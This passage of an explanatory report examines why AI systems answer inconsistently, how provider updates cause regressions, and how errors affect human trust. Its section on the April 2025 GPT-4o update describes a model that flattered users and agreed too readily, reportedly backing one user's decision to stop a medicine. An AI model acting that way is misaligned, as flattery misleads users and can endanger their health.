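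Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate, and variance accounted for less of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. Setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced variance's share for every model except Sonnet 4.

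Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. This is also why a majority vote helps agent B but not agent A. Averaging is much less useful to an agent that acts in the real world, because it can't send a supplier five different emails and average them.

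The study did not test why longer work produces less consistent errors, but Hägele and colleagues suggest that small variations accumulate over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them.

### The dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI*

The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, also suggested that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by "incoherent", because it ignores how many errors a system makes. For example, an agent that failed each task at random once in a thousand attempts would have an error-incoherence of 0.999. RobertM also called the results on model size mixed at best, and thought they could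 not support predictions about superintelligence.

The research team replied in the comments that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. They revised the paper and the accompanying blog post. One researcher, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, still defended using measured trends to predict the failures of much more capable systems. He considered the link between task length and inconsistent errors extremely robust.

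*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that link but questions its cause. A long argument may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies, so a developer could not tell from a high score what to fix.

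For people deciding whether to rely on a product, the finding about length, which all three critics accept in some form, matters more than the argument about superintelligence. The finding suggests that failures on long tasks are more likely than failures on short ones to disappear on another attempt. This helps users who can recognise a failure and try again, but it hurts those who can't, because one success on a long task is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

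### One question, ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested consistency on a much simpler task. They took 719 hypotheses from business research published since 2021 and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They then compared the answers with the published findings. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Neither is a leading model now, and GPT-5 mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models even then.

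| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The paper emphasises that in 2025 the model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But it was wrong all ten times on about half of these, so it contradicted itself on only 13.2% of the hypotheses.

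About 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers (13.9 of the 20 percentage points) were on hypotheses it got wrong every time. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask a question several times and compare the answers. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but in their experiment it could have exposed at most about 30% of the errors.

The model also answered "true" far too often. It was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported, so a program that answered "true" every time would have scored at least 76%, with perfect repeatability. The model's 80% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. It is also less impressive than the paper's adjustment for guessing implies, because that adjustment assumes a guesser would be right half the time.

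The authors also acknowledge that a published result does not prove a hypothesis true or false. This limitation affects the accuracy figures but not the 13.2%, because the model contradicted itself on those hypotheses whether or not they were true.

### Requests that differ only in form

Users rarely repeat a request word for word. A language model calculates its probabilities from the exact text it receives, so "Review this contract" and "Check this agreement for risks" lead to different calculations. Changing the layout, translating the request, or reordering the answer options also changes the calculation. The results will match only if the model has learned that the difference doesn't matter. For example, if it has learned to favour the first option in a list, reordering the options can change its answer.

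Early models could be extremely sensitive to such changes. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts of the prompt, and the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B shifted by as much as 76 percentage points. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) complained in *POSIX* that standard benchmarks and announcements of new models usually ignored the problem.

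*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that crude scoring caused much of the sensitivity to prompt wording that earlier studies reported. Automatic scorers often look for the answer in a fixed form, such as a letter after the word "Answer". If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "The second option is correct", the scorer may mark a right answer wrong. When the researchers used a language model to judge the answers instead, accuracy varied much less from one prompt to another and was higher on average. Carefully designed scoring rules gave similarly stable results. On newer benchmarks, the ranking of models also stayed similar across 12 versions of the prompt, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

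These results are a good reason to distrust the most dramatic older figures. They are weaker evidence that rewording is harmless, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a new wording corrects five answers and makes five others wrong, the average does not change, but anyone who relies on one of the newly wrong answers is worse off.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models performed on 600 instructions and on bulleted-list versions intended to contain the same information. With the lists, the models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, although three of the smaller ones kept only 86% to 92%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average barely changed, but its success rate on database queries fell from 93.9% to 81.5% and its score for writing captions rose from 45.6 to 53.3.

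Rigid scoring probably doesn't explain the drop on database queries, because the researchers ran the queries to score them. But the rewriting may have lost some information. All the instructions were in English, so the experiment can't show how much a translation would change the results.

Deciding which requests are equivalent can also be hard. A lawyer might reasonably write a shorter document in response to "Check this agreement for risks" than to "Review this contract". Both answers should mention the renewal clause, and a test of robustness should concentrate on requirements that both requests share.

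### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Someone may ask for a contract review, mention in the next message that their company is the customer, and add later that it plans to leave within a year. Laban and colleagues designed their main experiment to test how this affects a model's work.

The researchers split each instruction into pieces of information. One arithmetic problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the target and the two rates in later messages, with at most one piece of information in each. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The six kinds of task were writing code, writing database queries, writing commands for software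 tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarizing. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each form, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

In the main result, scores fell from about 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once to 65% when it received the instruction in pieces. Across all six tasks, including captions and summaries, where scores were low to begin with, the models lost an average of 39% of their original score. The best models lost about as large a share as the weaker ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

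Laban and colleagues compared scores across ten runs of each instruction to find out whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile score, which is close to the best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction.

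On tasks that the researchers scored as right or wrong, a gap of 50 points means that about half of the instructions produced a mixture of successes and failures. But an instruction that succeeds eight times out of ten gets the same unreliability score as one that succeeds five times out of ten, although most users would much prefer the first.

The models often went wrong by answering too soon. They filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and kept relying on it after the user supplied different information. Similarly, a contract reviewer that assumed its user was the supplier might keep treating the long renewal term as an advantage. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long answers that introduced further assumptions.

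Lowering the temperature helped far less in conversation than with a single request. The table gives unreliability in points, so lower is better. In the conversations, the simulated user was set to the same temperature as the model.

| | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
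| Spread over a conversation | 49.8 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 29.7 |

The small differences that remain at temperature zero have more chances to grow in a conversation. One changed word in the first reply can change what the user says next, and therefore the second reply, just as one changed search can lead an agent to take different steps.

Repeating the information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in conversation, 76.6 when the user restated everything in a final message, and 93.0 with the original instruction. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect all their requirements in one message and start again. The 95.1% result for bulleted lists supports this advice, since those lists contained the same pieces of information in a single message.

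Real conversations differ from these simulations in ways that could make the true effect larger or smaller. The simulated user never gave up or contradicted itself, and always supplied everything the model needed, so Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem. But few people reveal a request one fact at a time, and nobody told the models to expect missing information. A product that instructs the model to ask questions before answering might do better. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem, so the problem does not depend on splitting requests into extremely small pieces.

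The models in that study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with the leading models of 2026. Newer work suggests training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reused the test instructions and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait for the missing information and then answer as if it had received everything at once. Its accuracy in conversation rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The method uses the model's own single-message answers as the standard, so it can't be expected to correct errors the model also makes when it has the whole instruction.

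Newer models also lose accuracy as a conversation continues. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents on a series of related requests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. GPT-5.4-mini fell by only 2.1 points, but it was less accurate to begin with, at 57.6%. Opus 4.8's loss of 6.1 points is not directly comparable with the 25 points in the earlier study, because *ToolTurns* asks new questions as the conversation goes on, whereas Laban and colleagues revealed a single question gradually. The scoring in *ToolTurns* may also distort the decline, because the judge is not given the evidence that an agent's tools returned for earlier requests.

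Users also change their minds, which neither experiment covers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes treat something the user mentioned as if it still applies when it no longer does. If a lawyer tells a contract reviewer to apply last year's standard terms and then withdraws the instruction, the old terms could still influence the review.

### What determinism is good for

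A deterministic system, which always gives the same result for the same request, makes faults much easier to investigate. A developer who can reproduce a review that missed the renewal clause can change one part of the scaffold, run the review again and see whether the clause appears. If the system isn't deterministic, the fault might disappear on the next run regardless of what the developer changed.

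Repeatability also helps with audits. An auditor can repeat a recorded request and confirm that the system produced the answer on file. This requires the same version of the model, and Thinking Machines cautions that different chips or software versions can change the numbers. For an agent, the auditor would also need a record of every reply from its tools. If the auditor only needs to know what the system told a customer, a secure log of requests and answers is enough and costs far less than making the whole service deterministic.

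A deterministic system can still give wrong answers, as the scaffold that always drops page 31 showed. Its answer may also change when a single word of the request changes. Adding "please" to the instruction creates a new request, and where two possible next words were nearly tied, the model may now choose the other one.

Determinism also changes how people need to test a system. Sending the same request to a deterministic reviewer a thousand times provides no more evidence than sending it once. To find out how often it misses renewal clauses, the legal department would have to give it many different contracts and word the instruction in the different ways its lawyers do.

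## How updates change a system that users already rely on

Answers can vary even when nobody changes the system. Providers also change their systems, often without changing the name. If the legal department tested its contract reviewer on a hundred contracts in July and the vendor updated it in September, the July results are for a version the department no longer uses. Even if the update improved the reviewer overall, it may have caused regressions, meaning the reviewer now does worse at some things it used to do well.

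### What can change under one name

A product such as ChatGPT has several layers, and its provider can change each of them separately.

| Layer | What it does | How a change might show in a contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, from which the model calculates its probabilities | The reviewer gets better at spotting renewal clauses but worse at reading tables |
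| System instructions | Standing text that the scaffold adds to every request | Reviews become shorter and leave out minor clauses |
| Default reasoning effort | How long the model works on a problem unless the user chooses otherwise | Reviews arrive sooner but miss a link between pages 4 and 31 |
| Memory handling | Which earlier messages, documents and reasoning the model receives again | The reviewer forgets that the user is the customer |
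| Routing | Which model or group of servers handles a request | Some reviews are careful and others careless |
| Serving hardware and software | The chips that run the model and the programs that control them | Odd words appear, or close decisions go the other way |

Different versions of a model can share the same name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT but left the July versions running in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. Two colleagues who both used "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month, one in ChatGPT and the other in Codex, could have been using different models. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (a technical report on a model) for the update, distinguishes the versions by month because their names are the same.

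According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 to make the model's tone more measured. The update applied to both ChatGPT and the API, which lets other companies' software use the models. Three days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

Many updates are improvements. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, reports that responses falling short of the company's standards in such conversations decreased by 65% to 80%. This is a large gain, but it doesn't show whether the model's contract reviews changed.

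Some providers offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they promise not to change. A snapshot fixes the weights, but the provider can still change the servers that run it, and a vendor can still change the scaffold around it.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The first widely cited measurement of such changes was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that passed an online checker exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

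The drop in coding scores was mostly due to a change in format. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the checker treated them as part of the program. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, so the newer version was better at writing code.

The arithmetic test had a different flaw, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Every number in it was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of non-primes and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The lower score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

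The formatting change was still a problem for some users. Company software that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program could have stopped working in June, even though the code itself had improved. Whether an update counts as a regression depends partly on what people have built around the old version.

### Negative flips

An average can also rise while a system gets worse at the tasks its users depend on. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises a contract reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 85%:

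| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 76% | 4% |
| Old version wrong | 9% | 11% |

Of all the contracts, 9% went from wrong to right and 4% went from right to wrong, so accuracy rose five points. The two versions could have had the same average accuracies with anywhere from zero to 15% negative flips. The figure would be 15% if the old version was right about every contract that the new version gets wrong.

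Negative flips can do more harm than an equal number of new successes does good, because users have arranged their work around the old version. Suppose the department has learned which contracts the old version handles correctly and uses it only for those. As in the earlier example, a correct review saves £100 and a wrong one costs £900. Out of every 100 contracts, the department delegated 80 and gained £8,000. The new version gets four of those 80 wrong, so the gain falls to £4,000. It also handles nine contracts that the old version got wrong, but these add nothing until the lawyers discover that they can delegate them. If the lawyers knew which contracts the new version could handle, the gain would be £8,500, but learning that takes time and some costly mistakes.

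Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied negative flips in image-recognition systems in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They argued that reducing inconsistency between versions can matter as much in practice as reducing the overall error rate. They trained the new model to match the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right, so that it would keep the old model's successes without copying its mistakes.

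Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. In *MUSCLE*, they replaced a base model with a newer one and repeated the same additional training for particular tasks. Some answers that had been right became wrong. A further training step designed to keep the versions compatible reduced these negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most of them remained even in the best case.

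Random variation can make it difficult to count negative flips, which are tasks that a system completed before an update but fails afterward. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and attempts each one twice with no update in between, about 16% of the tasks (0.8 × 0.2) will go from success to failure, and another 16% will go from failure to success. A tester who ran the old and new versions once each could easily blame the update for such flips. Comparing several runs of each task reduces the problem. A task that goes from nine successes in ten to two in ten has probably become harder for the system, whereas a drop from nine to eight could easily be chance.

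### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. According to Infobae (2026), one person said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, though not all of them had necessarily received sycophantic answers.

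The cause was in the training, where developers reward a model for the kinds of answers they want. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, so this encouraged the model to flatter them.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its automated evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Running the existing tests more often would not have helped, since a model can flatter people on every run.

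OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a release, and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problems to three bugs in the systems that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

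The first bug, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect many people because each of them sends many messages. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In reality the errors clustered, because a server that had handled one request was likely to handle the follow-ups. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

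The second bug came from a wrong setting on some of the chips. Starting on 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might include Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Before drawing a word, Anthropic's software narrowed the candidates with a fast, approximate method. A fault in the compiler, which translates software into instructions for the chips, could make this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If a contract reviewer gave "yes" a probability of 70% after "Renews automatically:" and the software discarded it, the answer would probably be "no", though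 the same request might work perfectly on the next attempt.

This third bug, a compiler fault, had existed for some time, but a workaround for a related problem had inadvertently masked it. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 because parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and gave different results for which word was most likely. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believed it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

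Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, 38 days after the first bug appeared. Corrected routing reached the last affected platform, Amazon's, by 18 September.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and their results were too noisy. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

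### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the scaffold:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
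| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. A company using Opus 4.6 through the API would therefore have seen none of them, while a programmer using the same model in Claude Code might have seen all three.

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because the model sometimes worked for so long that the product seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had been much faster but slightly worse on most tasks, and the company decided that the extra speed was worth the loss. It explained the change in the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic decided that it had made the wrong trade-off and reversed the change.

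The second change had a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working but lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored text.

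This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so short tests would miss it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

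The third change was an instruction to Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The company tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

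A drop of that size is easy to miss. On a test of 500 tasks with a success rate of about 80%, the difference between two independent sets of runs typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. One bad result among many evaluations could also be chance, and Anthropic did not publish a margin of error. But the drop appeared in two models, so chance is a less likely explanation. The company did not explain why a limit on length would harm the code. An agent reads the notes it writes between actions before it continues, so shorter notes may give it less to work from.

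Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system instructions and to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce quality. It also said that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and it reset subscribers' usage limits. It had made similar promises in September 2025, but those mainly concerned the servers. Continuous tests of the models on those servers would not necessarily have exposed a fault in Claude Code's memory.

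### Shorter answers from GPT-6 Luna, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. The previous version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), was only 22 days old. According to Infobae, the update applied to people who used ChatGPT for free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers received it only after they had used up their GPT-6 messages, so the model they were using could change during the day.

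In an addendum to the system card published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of the measures it used. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI showed the error rates in a chart without giving exact figures in the text, but it published scores for its tests on health questions:

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
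|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers became about 12% shorter, and every health score fell. The drop was largest on the hard questions, where the new version scored about 16% lower than the old one, and smallest on the professional ones. The adjustment for length makes it less likely that the HealthBench scores fell only because the answers were shorter. OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new MentalHealthBench score. If the old score was about as uncertain, the drop of 3.05 points is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

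These figures do not show that brevity caused the errors, because the same update also changed the model's tone. They also do not show how many previously correct answers became wrong. A somewhat higher error rate could come from a few of these negative flips, or from many that were partly offset by newly correct answers.

In the three earlier cases, users noticed a problem that the company had missed or underestimated. Here, OpenAI released the update despite having measured the loss, which it did not promise to reverse. The website Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update included no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery. Users could therefore see part of what the new version had lost but had little evidence of what they had gained.

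### What each kind of change tells users

Once the provider has fixed a bug, the system should behave as it did before, and results from tests run before the bug become useful again after a quick check that the old behaviour has returned. Work produced while the bug was present may need to be checked again. For example, someone who used Sonnet 4 for contract reviews in late August 2025 would have had good reason to recheck them, because a review would not show which server had produced it.

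When the provider has made a deliberate trade-off, users can't assume that the old behaviour will return. The reduction in Claude Code's reasoning effort was one example, though users could undo it by choosing a higher setting. Without such a setting, they need to test the new version on their own tasks to decide whether it is still good enough. The limit on length was also deliberate, but Anthropic did not know what harm it would do. With GPT-4o, OpenAI similarly chose to reward users' approval without foreseeing how much flattery would result.

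Announcing a trade-off gives users the chance to test the new version before they rely on it. After the Luna update, for example, a charity that used the free version to draft health leaflets could have started checking them more carefully that day. But an announcement only helps the people who see it, and someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in is unlikely to read an addendum to a system card. The charity also can't tell from average scores whether its own leaflets will be among the negative flips.

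The evidence about all four cases comes mainly from the companies themselves. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change by repeating the same tests, but they can rarely establish its cause without the companies' internal records. Some of the companies' admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more credible, but the companies also decide which incidents to explain and how to describe them. In its account of the Claude Code problems, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. It also described lowering the default reasoning effort even though its own tests had shown slightly worse results. Both statements can be true if "models" means the weights, but someone using Claude Code experiences the whole product.

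Four published cases also cannot show how common such problems are. Users complained loudly about three of them, and a regression that affected only a few people's tasks might never have led to an investigation.

Users may also have to act before the provider knows what has happened. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a problem affecting three parts of the API, but its first notice gave no cause. A business that relied on the model could have checked more of its results or paused unsupervised work that morning, but it could not yet have known which earlier results to recheck or whether the old behaviour would return.

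## What inconsistency does to people's trust

People's trust in a system can differ from their use of it, and both can differ from what its reliability warrants. After Tuesday's review missed the renewal clause, one lawyer in the department might stop using the AI reviewer. Another might say she no longer trusts it but keep using it because she has no time to read forty pages herself. A third might never hear about the omission.

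Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automatic systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences, along with workload, time and people's confidence in their own skill.

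In their account, trust rests on a system's performance (what it does, including how reliable and predictable it has been), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A lawyer might trust the contract reviewer because it found the last twenty renewal clauses, because she understands how it searches a document, or because the vendor designed it for supplier contracts. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. Most chatbot users know little about how the system works, so their trust depends heavily on its performance, where inconsistency shows.

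Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls excessive reliance on automation misuse. Lee and See use that paper's companion term, disuse, for rejecting a system that would have helped. As an example of misuse, they describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

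A user whose trust matches a system's average reliability can still trust it too much on some tasks and too little on others. If an AI contract reviewer handles every typed contract correctly and fails on every scan, a lawyer who trusts it moderately with everything will check typed contracts unnecessarily and accept some bad reviews of scans. She would do better to trust it completely with typed contracts and not at all with scans.

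### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how people respond to an algorithm's errors. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. First, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction close to the truth.

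The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for tasks about students, and 90% to 97% more for tasks about airline passenger numbers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. In one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the difference for that group could have been due to chance. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so injured pride doesn't fully explain the result.

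People were more forgiving of human errors than of the model's. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

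The word "aversion" sometimes overstates the effect. In the biggest experiment, with 1,036 people, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its results, and 55% still chose it if they had.

That experiment also shows that people's expectations can become more realistic while their decisions get worse. Participants had to rank the 50 US states by number of airline passengers. The control group expected the model to rank about 30 states exactly right. People who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer to the true figure of 6. But the bonus depended on choosing the better forecaster, and the model was much better than the participants, who ranked about two states exactly right.

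These experiments measured the effect of error, not inconsistency. A fixed statistical formula gives the same prediction for the same student every time. Participants rated the model as better than people at weighing information consistently, but they still lost confidence in it. An AI company that made its contract reviewer perfectly repeatable could still lose customers who noticed its mistakes.

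### When people keep trusting

Some researchers call a preference for advice from algorithms "algorithm appreciation", the opposite of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups leaned towards appreciation, with more confidence in the model than in themselves. The same person could therefore show appreciation before seeing an algorithm's errors and aversion afterwards.

Aversion also depends on how large the errors are. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a series of experiments on choosing between AI and human forecasters, aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. Dietvorst and colleagues expected some such limit, but they still found aversion when human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model. Together, these results suggest that people don't start forgiving mistakes at any single level of accuracy.

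In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who could see the outcomes generally came to trust an accurate AI more over time. But their trust fell after cases in which they had relied on the AI and it had done worse than they would have done alone, and they performed worse on the next case. This analysis was exploratory, so it is better evidence that both effects exist than of their size.

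Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust in a model, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with the accuracy people observed. For example, a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy may do little to reassure a department that has just found three mistakes.

People may be more willing to use an AI system if they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey concluded in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Lawyers, for example, might be more willing to use an AI reviewer if they could edit its list of clauses. But that would be an improvement only if the reviewer, with their edits, was reliable enough for the job.

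### Confident errors and slow recovery

An AI system that states how confident it is gives users a way to decide which answers to believe. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when that stated confidence is briefly unreliable. Participants played a betting game with a simulated AI that answered 60 questions. They saw each answer with a confidence score, judged whether it was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers.

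Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy. A control group saw this behaviour throughout. For another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal.

Those five errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5. Participants also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging 78% correctly compared with 89% in the control group. They earned about 4.0 cents per question after the errors, while the control group earned 5.2. A third group, which saw five correct answers with very low confidence, earned 4.2. Unwarranted low confidence therefore also reduced earnings, though people reacted less strongly to it.

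Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

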